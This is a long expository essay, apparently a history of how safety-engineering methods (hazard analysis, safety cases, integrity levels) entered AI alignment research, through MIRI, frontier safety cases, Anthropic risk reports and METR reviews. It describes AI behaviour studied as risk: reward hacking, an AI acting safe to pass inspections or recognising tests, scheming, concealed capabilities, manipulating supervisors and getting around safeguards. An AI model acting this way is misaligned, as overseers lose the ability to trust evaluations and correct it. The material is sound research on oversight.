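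Assurance 2.0 addresses Leveson's objection in principle, because it makes the search for danger part of the argument for safety. It still depends on people willing to look for problems and managers willing to act on them. By 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had used the underlying ideas in training courses and research projects with some success, but they were still planning to evaluate countercases in practice.

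### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The evidence on safety cases is thin, partly because they usually arrive with other reforms. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and working practices. Any or all of these changes could have caused later improvements. Researchers cannot easily run a controlled experiment, since major accidents are rare and no regulator would require safety cases from a randomly chosen half of its nuclear plants.

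Bloomfield and Rushby, experienced engineers who also advocate safety cases, judged that the method had served traditional critical systems well. But airliners reached an excellent safety record largely under detailed standards. There is better evidence that publishing a safety case helps in a smaller way, by giving outsiders something to check. Outsiders can see SMIRK's results for the construction worker and its two different limits because Borg and colleagues released their requirements and test results, which is more than companies usually publish.

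Bloomfield and Rushby have also become more cautious about what an argument can achieve for AI. They saw existing safety cases struggle with autonomous systems that use machine learning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they wrote that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, so engineers must thoroughly understand how a system's critical components work. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround it with simpler components and make safety depend on it as little as possible.

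In a self-driving car, however, the simpler components also depend on perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a car needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception. They suggest placing less trust in any one network, for example by using several different ones, but accept that some work on making the networks themselves trustworthy is necessary.

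*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that making the AI itself safe should still come second to using it safely. It says that as systems contain more AI, attention tends to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and that the opposite is needed because a network's errors become dangerous only through the system that acts on them.

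## What did early alignment researchers take from safety engineering?

Between about 2011 and 2016, early alignment researchers mainly took analogies from safety engineering. They pointed to autopilots and spacecraft to argue that developers must design for safety from the start, but adopted few of the engineers' methods for doing so. Safety engineers mostly tried to keep a system safe without relying on the neural network inside it. Alignment researchers were thinking about AI far more capable than people, and many doubted that any safeguard around such a system would hold.

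### A call for AI safety engineering

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which expanded a 2011 conference paper, Yampolskiy and Fox called for a new field named "AI Safety Engineering" to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI with roughly human-level ability or above. They complained that machine ethics researchers mostly debated which moral theory to build into machines, and they wanted to add applied science and engineering.

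The new field's grand challenge would be to develop safety mechanisms for AI that redesigns itself, which would have to keep working after thousands of generations of changes without human involvement. Yampolskiy and Fox thought the AI would need safe and stable goals from the beginning, because an AI much more intelligent than people could probably get around any rule or limit on its behaviour. Ideally, each version would also prove that it and any planned upgrade were safe, in a form outsiders could check. They recognised that this might be impossible. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound, and an AI might face the same obstacle when it tried to prove that its successor was safe.

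As a stopgap, they discussed confining an AI and asking it only "safe questions", whose possible answers people have fixed in advance and can check. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist could ask the AI which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years but could not introduce a dangerous cure, because a person designed both. The answer would also be too short to hide much of a message.

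This proposal treats confinement as a problem in computer security. Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted expert boards to review AGI research, as boards already review medical experiments. They took the name and ambition of safety engineering, but did not use hazard analysis, integrity levels or safety cases. They also rejected constraints on behaviour as a lasting solution, although engineers depend on such constraints when they put a runtime monitor around an untrusted controller.

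### What Muehlhauser found in the engineering literature

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, drew more directly on what engineers had written. In an August 2013 MIRI essay, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Muehlhauser set out a common view of AI reliability. Black-box testing gives some confidence in a system, but engineers can check more if they can also see how it works. Unfortunately, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent.

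Muehlhauser drew his evidence from people who had considered neural networks for safety-critical work. Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts distrusted even very accurate networks because nobody could prove they would perform well on every possible input. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that developers could learn little about why a network gave a particular result from inspecting its weights. Muehlhauser also quoted Zeshan Kurd, one of the York researchers who had proposed safety criteria for neural networks. Car engineers were raising the same objections as they tried to apply ISO 26262.

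Muehlhauser also reported limits of formal methods. John Fox, a specialist in medical AI, had warned in 1993 that a proof of safety was only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. In CICS, a software project often cited as a major success for formal methods, developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

In the essay, Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent AI methods and in ways to make opaque ones easier to inspect. Researchers were already trying to extract readable rules from neural networks and to find the inputs that most strongly activated a given neuron. He was unsure how far the ranking of methods would hold for larger systems. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but this may not be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes.

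### Two cultures of safety

MIRI also interviewed researchers who worked on high-assurance systems, which need unusually strong evidence that they will behave as intended. MIRI's *Conversations* page lists Kathleen Fisher among its interviewees. She was then a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and created its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, according to London Tech Week's *Kathleen Fisher*.

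In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser drew on conversations rather than a survey to describe two cultures among AI scientists. Most machine learning researchers seemed to favour building a working system by ordinary methods and trying to make it safe near the end. People who worked on safety-critical systems, such as Kathleen Fisher, tended to think that strong guarantees required designing for safety "from the ground up". Vassev, a software engineer who had worked with NASA and the European Space Agency, leaned towards designing for safety from the start but thought both approaches had a place, depending on how much safety mattered.

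Like functional-safety engineers, Vassev derived safety requirements from an analysis of hazards. Muehlhauser asked which formal requirements would give more confidence that a self-driving car would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev suggested listing the critical situations and specifying a response to each, such as slowing to 20 mph near a school. This approach protects the car only in situations that someone thought to list, the same weakness John Fox had identified in 1993.

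Muehlhauser also asked how much formal methods could improve a space probe's chance of success. Vassev's intuition was that formal methods, together with the better requirements and tests they made possible, might support a safety guarantee of up to 99%. That would be excellent for a space probe, but it is far too low for an airliner.

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, proposed limiting what engineers have to verify. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, he recommended separating a system's high-level decisions from the modules that handle planning and other lower-level work. Engineers would write the decision-making part as logical rules and keep it small, because proofs become impractical for large programs. Fisher had also noticed robot designers adding a "governor" that checks each proposed action before the robot takes it. Muehlhauser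 asked whether a logical decision-maker could keep this role as systems approached human-like general reasoning, and Fisher thought it could.

John Fox was more doubtful. In MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*, he said that standard techniques were probably good enough for robots that do simple chores. One such technique is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines how each part of a process could deviate from its intended operation. But people would expect an AGI to deal with hazards its designers could not anticipate, and Fox saw no convincing reason to believe existing techniques could guarantee the safety of even a superintelligent medical system.

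Fox also concluded from experience in medicine that the AI business would probably need regulation. Fox had once assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care, as drug companies must, but found that commercial suppliers put customers first and safety last.

### Autopilots and Mars probes

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptics: Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Steinhardt and Amodei later helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

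Muehlhauser compared safe AGI to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour design it very differently from engineers who only want to solve a problem with little effort. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other techniques, which someone who had thought about safety from the beginning would not design. He also mentioned Mars robots, whose engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause errors. He thought an AGI would deserve even more effort because its failure would be much worse.

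Yudkowsky thought these comparisons might help people who had never seen how much work goes into verifying a computer chip or a spacecraft. But they made the problem look too easy, because an AGI's circumstances would change and it would modify itself.

Yudkowsky accepted ordinary statistics when trials are independent and come from the same distribution. After 1,000 successful trials of this kind, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives almost the same answer, 1 ÷ 1,002. However, circumstances change between 10,000 successes in simulation and one use in the real world, so they do not meet his conditions.

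Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it can do this only by making people happy, its programmers see thousands of good results and believe they have built an AI that causes happiness. Once it is powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers the world with smiley faces. The programmers misunderstood its goal, even though the AI could tell smiles from happiness all along. This is a form of distribution shift caused by the AI's own growing abilities rather than by new roads or weather.

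Each change a self-modifying AI makes to its code could permanently alter its purpose. If each change independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes safely is 37%. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the part of the AI that approves changes to be as dependable as a mathematical proof, so that the risk would not build up. Mistakes in goals would also be harder to correct than mistakes in beliefs. An AI with a false belief can notice that its predictions are wrong, but no observation would show it that its goal has changed.

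Aviation authorities later avoided a milder version of this problem by excluding systems that keep learning in service. Yudkowsky could not use that solution because he expected people and AI systems to build advanced AI together.

### What Steinhardt and Amodei disputed

Steinhardt thought the Mars comparison failed for a different reason. The rover's engineers could take advantage of a very restricted environment, because in space "there's not that much stuff". Steinhardt agreed that a superintelligent AI would need much more safety work, but did not want that work to rely entirely on formal proofs. Amodei summed up the disagreement as whether developers should respond to greater complexity by trying harder to get proofs or by thinking more statistically.

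The gap was smaller than this suggests. Yudkowsky wanted proofs only about how the AI reasons and changes itself, and did not expect anyone to prove theorems about the outside world. Amodei asked him about a vision system that used statistical learning and whose workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with including one in a safe AI, as long as its learning algorithm was well understood and it supplied beliefs instead of making decisions. This resembles Michael Fisher's proposal to verify only the part of a system that makes decisions.

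They disagreed more seriously about when safety work had to begin. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers had done on safety, the later in development they could add it. He and Amodei also doubted the story about smiles. The world changes all the time, so they expected an AI that could not cope with change to fail long before it became powerful. Amodei suggested that being safe and working properly might therefore go together. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe.

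In 2013, Karnofsky questioned whether anyone needed to solve these problems by pure theory yet. He argued that researchers would have better tools once they could experiment on more advanced AI. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI might manipulate the people supervising it, and that nobody had a concrete plan to prevent this.

Neither side had direct evidence about future AI systems, but Steinhardt had a better sense of where AI was going. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing around. Developers went on to build the most capable AI systems from large neural networks that they only partly understood, not from the transparent designs MIRI preferred. They did not need transparency to make AI capable, but they may still need it to make AI safe.

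### Was a self-driving car the same kind of problem?

On 21 January 2014, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed how to interest other researchers, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Steinhardt advised starting with the harm that badly engineered systems had caused and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Researchers could accept this argument without sharing MIRI's views on superintelligence. Muehlhauser had already drafted a version titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people feared it would attract work of little value for advanced AI. MIRI's workshops had lent this fear some support. Researchers who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work very close to MIRI's concerns and still produce nothing it could use.

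Muehlhauser thought a self-improving AGI posed a different kind of problem from a near-future self-driving car. Developers can test a car, turn it off, adjust it and test it again, but an AGI might be too capable for them to do that safely. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the company's engineers could still study the crash and correct the software. Muehlhauser's argument applies only to an AI that could resist correction or do irreparable harm in a single failure. For weaker systems, Steinhardt's advice to work through a continuous range of increasingly hard problems was more practical, although Steinhardt accepted that methods for the easier problems might not work on the harder ones.

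The conversation also produced a proposal. Gerwin Klein and colleagues had formally verified seL4, a small program at the centre of an operating system, while leaving the drivers and other surrounding software unverified. Muehlhauser imagined a future AI with a verified core, perhaps "a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4", that made its main decisions, and unverified modules for vision and movement. This would have borrowed an engineering method, not just an analogy, but it didn't specify what the core should aim for. Steinhardt noted that experts could already prove that programs met formal requirements, but found it much harder to write requirements that captured what people wanted. Engineers had run into the same difficulty with the requirement "detect all pedestrians".

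### Why MIRI chose mathematics

In a blog post that August, MIRI (2014) said it would mostly study what to require of an AGI, rather than extend existing tools for checking that a system meets its specification. Its examples of work on those tools included HACMS and better model checkers, which are programs that search a system's possible states for violations of a requirement. Researchers studying requirements could use simplified mathematical models to expose gaps in their understanding. MIRI chose this work because it hoped to understand the whole problem better and because few other people were doing it.

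The post mentioned the Simplex architecture as one possible check on an AGI, but warned that a system which did not help to regulate itself might look for loopholes in its restrictions. It also warned that an AGI that can predict how its programmers think may calculate that passing a safety inspection would serve its goals, and choose actions that make it look safer than it is. Engineers were used to components that failed an inspection or passed it by chance, but not to ones that changed their behavior in order to pass. On Bloomfield and Rushby's later measure of evidence, a pass by such an AGI would have a strength of zero, because a dangerous system would be as likely to pass as a safe one.

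MIRI's post described proofs about AGI as especially strong probabilistic evidence rather than certainty, because their assumptions could be wrong.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) took the approach Steinhardt had recommended. It argued that researchers could study accidents in modern machine learning without invoking superintelligence. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or other mistakes in building the system. This definition is broader than ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, which requires a malfunction, because it includes harm from a robot that correctly pursues a badly chosen objective.

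"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five problems: avoiding side effects such as broken vases, preventing reward hacking (the robot might close its eyes so it sees no mess), supervising work that is impractical to check often, exploring without causing disasters, and coping with conditions that differ from those in training (distribution shift).

For several of these problems, Amodei and colleagues discussed safeguards that resemble established engineering methods. One was reachability analysis, which control engineers use to work out which states a system can reach from its current one.

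| Safeguard | Similar engineering method | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A robot helicopter climbs automatically when it gets too close to the ground | Runtime monitor | Designers must know in advance everything that could go wrong |
| A learning system tries an action only if a trusted controller could recover from it | Simplex architecture | Developers need a trusted controller and a model of the surroundings |
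| A system acts cautiously when it is uncertain | Reachability analysis | The team knew of no work combining this with detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Developers leave a deliberate weakness and stop the system if it exploits it | Alarm | A capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it |

Amodei and colleagues suggested these ideas for research and did not test them in the paper. They expected automatic overrides to work well for a helicopter but not for a system that ran a power grid, because such a system could fail in too many ways to list. They wanted methods that would work across many tasks, whereas a safety engineer normally starts with the hazards of one system.

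"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" devoted one paragraph to researchers who study cyber-physical systems, meaning computer systems that interact with the physical world. It praised an "impressive and successful effort" to formally verify the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, for which formal verification was often not feasible.

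That was a fair description of large networks, although Katz and colleagues proved properties of the small ACAS Xu networks the following year. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the rest of safety engineering, because a team can analyse hazards, write a safety case or appoint an independent assessor without proving anything about a neural network. "Concrete Problems" discussed none of these methods.

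## Which safety engineering ideas later entered alignment research?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out most of safety engineering's methods, but alignment researchers took up some of them over the next decade. They adapted methods such as hazard analysis and the safety case, and in other cases borrowed only a word and gave it a new meaning. A borrowed practice matters most when it changes a decision, for example when a company delays a release because it cannot complete its safety argument, but examples of this are much harder to find than examples of borrowed words or methods.

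### Borrowing between 2016 and 2022

In "Engineering Safety in Machine Learning" (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney defined safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing enough about them. Varshney then took four general strategies from other branches of engineering and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

| Strategy | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
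|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fill an airship with helium instead of hydrogen | Use a model people can interpret, and remove inputs that have no causal link to the answer |
| Safety reserves | Build a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load | Train for the worst plausible mix of inputs as well as the average one |
| Safe failure | Make a train brake if the driver lets go of a handle | Let the model decline to answer when it is unsure, and pass the case to a person |
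| Procedural safeguards | Train operators and inspect equipment | Publish code and data so that outsiders can check them |

This counts as an adapted method because each row suggests something a developer can do. Salay and Czarnecki included interpretable models and causal features in their 2018 proposal for ISO 26262.

Ideas also moved from AI research into car engineering. In their 2017 analysis of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues cited Varshney's paper and "Concrete Problems", both from 2016. They took two hazards of reinforcement learning from "Concrete Problems": reward hacking, the basis of their example of the car that exploits its own sensors, and harmful side effects, such as a car breaking traffic laws to arrive sooner.

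In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Under specification, they separated what the designers want, what they write down (such as a reward function) and how the system behaves. Engineers make similar comparisons when they check that requirements are right and that a product meets them. Engineers use "assurance" to mean the work of producing justified confidence in a system, but DeepMind used it to mean monitoring a system in operation and being able to correct it or switch it off, which an engineer would call a safeguard. The division helped researchers sort their problems, but it did not require anyone to produce evidence that a system was safe.

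Researchers from the two fields also began to meet regularly. WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering, first took place in 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on computer safety. A second workshop, SafeAI, followed in January 2019 at a major AI conference. Its organisers included computer scientists, engineers and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied catastrophic risks at Cambridge. In 2020 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* in the Alignment Newsletter, introducing more alignment researchers to her view of accidents as failures of control.

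Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika made more use of the engineers' methods in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022). They applied hazard analysis to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They broke risk down roughly as

risk ≈ hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied three risk factors from safety engineering to AI research: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the high water, the exposure is the number of people in its path, and the vulnerability is how easily the water damages their homes. In AI research, alignment makes the model less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure by helping people notice and avoid hazards, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable. They also wrote a sheet of questions researchers could answer about how a project might affect existential risk.

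The sheet helps researchers decide what to study, whereas a safety engineer's hazard analysis produces requirements that a particular system must meet.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Alignment researchers have adopted the safety case more widely than any other engineering method. In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen published "Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems". They wanted developers to present a structured argument that an AI system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a particular setting. By catastrophe they meant harm on the scale of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

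In the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, a developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and states which outcomes would be unacceptable. The developer then justifies any assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and works out how each part could fail. Finally, the developer considers how several parts could cause harm together. The proposal also describes four kinds of argument that could support the result.

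| Argument | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Testers underestimate what it can do |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the AI if it tried | The AI gets around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but would not | It behaves well only when it expects a test |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers are mistaken or dishonest |

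They expected that as AI became more capable, developers would rely less on arguments that it is unable to cause harm and more on arguments that it is trustworthy. Arguments from trustworthiness are the most vulnerable to the problem MIRI warned about in 2014, that an AI might behave well in order to pass an inspection.

In "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" (October 2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, described how a company could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, and how a regulator could require one. Their version had four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It covered a wider range of dangers than Clymer and colleagues had, including a model that helps someone build a weapon. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a clear idea of what a complete safety case for frontier AI would look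 like.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers and their collaborators have outlined several. In one, Arthur Goemans and colleagues show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The developer first describes how an attacker might use the model, then derives simpler tasks that stand in for each attack. Testers set conditions for these tasks and run them. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it would also fail at the real attacks.

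Arguments of this kind can quickly become invalid. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The developer of such a model has to argue from the model's safeguards or trustworthiness instead. Other outlines from the Institute's programme cover both safeguards against misuse and training by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

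Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety policies, as Feakins and colleagues noted in their 2026 critique. The policies also contain something like integrity levels. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. However, each AI company sets its own levels, whereas car makers grade hazards against a shared industry standard.

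An integrity level in IEC 61508 also sets how much a safety function must reduce risk, and AI developers can sometimes measure a similar reduction. Feakins and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, which used extra training to reduce scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. The measured rate fell from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction is the minimum for SIL 1, the lowest grade. The reduction in actual use may be smaller, because a model that recognises a test may scheme less during it.

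### What safety engineers found missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, all at the University of York, wanted safety cases for frontier AI to succeed. But they pointed out that the people proposing the idea had justified it by the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Alignment researchers can't rely on that record if they leave out the techniques behind it.

Feakins and colleagues objected mainly that Clymer and colleagues concentrated on the decision to deploy. They thought this reduced the argument to the claim that a finished model is safe because its developers tested it and found nothing wrong. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin a project and keep revising it until they retire the system, so it can influence the design. Feakins and colleagues drew a comparison with aircraft engines, whose manufacturers test how an engine withstands a bird strike but also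 have to show that they made careful decisions throughout its design.

They sketched how a developer could record such decisions for a model that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so it adds further training or guardrails. A named person then has to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. That person also has to consider hazards created by these measures. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users. A safety case that starts at deployment could leave out most of this history.

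Feakins and colleagues also read Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They disagreed, because they thought a more capable and opaque system needed a safe organisation around it even more. Uber's weak supervision contributed to the Tempe crash, which supports their view.

They next objected to claims that had evidence but no argument. In the hacking outline, Goemans and colleagues claimed that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and placed evidence directly beneath the claim. The evidence might be a low score on a set of hacking exercises. The developer still has to explain why a low score means the model could not attack a real company, and why a more determined tester would not have got better results. Without that explanation, a reviewer has no specific reasoning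 to challenge.

The last major objection was that the hazard analysis was thin. Alignment researchers have concentrated on dangerous capabilities and on models that deceive their developers, and some count only catastrophic harm. Feakins and colleagues asked whether goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong objective, becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent system that schemes. A narrow definition of hazard may also exclude psychological harm from a model that tells users what they want to hear.

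Feakins and colleagues recommended that developers keep a log of hazards and use the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when the cost of further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They thought the principle would help with possible human extinction, where multiplying even a tiny probability by unlimited harm gives an unlimited risk. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is unlimited, no cost is disproportionate and the company could never justify deployment. Someone would first have to choose an acceptable probability, as aviation authorities did.

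### Possible replies

The proposers could answer the objection about timing by noting that AI developers usually cannot trace a model's behaviour to a particular choice in training, whereas an engine designer can explain how a thicker blade makes an engine safer. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model. This explains why early outlines relied on tests, but it doesn't justify leaving training out. Clymer and colleagues had said that their framework could also cover decisions about whether to continue training, and Hilton and colleagues discussed steps during development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledged both points but found the treatment too brief.

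The missing argument in the hacking outline is easier to supply. Goemans and colleagues had already explained how they derived their test tasks from possible attacks, so they could add the argument without abandoning the approach. The proposers could also defend their focus on catastrophes as a way to keep a safety case manageable, as long as the company deals with other harms elsewhere. But smaller incidents often give the first warning of larger ones, which weakens that defence.

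Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues objected that Britain's Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases. This objection is weak because those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted both. Their suggestion is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, which comes from the assurance field itself.

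### A safety argument or a risk report?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opposed the emphasis on safety cases and argued in 2025 that AI companies should publish risk reports instead. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thought safety cases had bad "epistemic effects", meaning they would harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson had raised a similar worry about confirmation bias in 2011.

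Feakins and colleagues replied that a proper safety case is itself a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They believed Greenblatt's criticism applied to the alignment version of safety cases rather than the engineering one. But BAE's engineers could draw on an established tradition when they prepared the Nimrod safety case, and they still treated it as paperwork, so better technique reduces the danger Greenblatt described but does not remove it.

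Cotra (2026) continued the dispute in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wanted outside investigators to behave more like scientists than auditors, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy the methods that worked, and outside scientists could judge whether the investigators were competent.

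Cotra's proposal is compatible with a good safety case, since a hypothesis about how a system might be dangerous is also a potential defeater, meaning a reason the safety argument could fail. She objects that companies have not yet made claims precise enough to begin such a case.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's documents combine the two approaches. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, co-wrote the report. Anthropic wrote it as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 of the policy introduced risk reports every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic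 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, several of which correspond to questions that safety engineers ask.

| Anthropic's claim | Related engineering question |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal | Did the tests reveal the worst the system could do? |
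| Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely | Do earlier products, the development process and the tests support confidence in this one? |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | Does the rest of the system cope when a component fails? |
| The analysis of threats is sufficient | Is the list of hazards complete? |

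This structure addresses part of the York critique. Anthropic considers whether training could have produced misalignment, as well as how the finished models behave in tests. It also treats the completeness of its threat analysis as a claim that needs support. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

That limitation affects how the claims combine. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, none of which it rates higher than "unlikely". Several pieces of weak evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 10% chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. An assessment catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the new model passes, the chance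 falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If misaligned models can recognise the assessment and behave well during it, the assessment catches none of them and the chance stays at 10%. Experience with earlier models would also be less reassuring, because they might have passed in the same way.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

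### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. The most relevant review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training.

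Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples they had seen, which Anthropic left out of the public version, also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the terms Clymer and colleagues proposed, METR largely accepted an argument from inability and doubted the arguments from control and trustworthiness. Its agreement may therefore not extend to the next, more capable model.

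METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had previously accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the support for them. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but found several supporting claims weak. It based some of its confidence on the weeks the model had been in use without a major incident. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, such a record justifies little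 confidence. After five weeks without an incident, an observer with no other information could not be 95% confident of getting through the next two days without one.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It based its agreement on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field.

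An engineer would find this combination of verdicts odd, because an assessor would normally send back an inadequate safety case even if the system was probably safe. METR was trying to estimate the risk as well as grade the argument, and it made sense to use every source it had for the estimate.

METR later had much wider access. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and describe important redactions.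 Cotra had accepted that investigators would have to leave out some commercial secrets, but after redactions on this scale, other scientists can check little of the reasoning and will find it difficult to form their own view.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI admitted outside reviewers to assess the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies.

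### Have these methods changed decisions?

Outside review has at least changed some documents. After criticising the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Evidence that safety arguments have stopped or delayed a model is much weaker. An aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft if the applicant's evidence is inadequate, but METR has no such power over an AI model.

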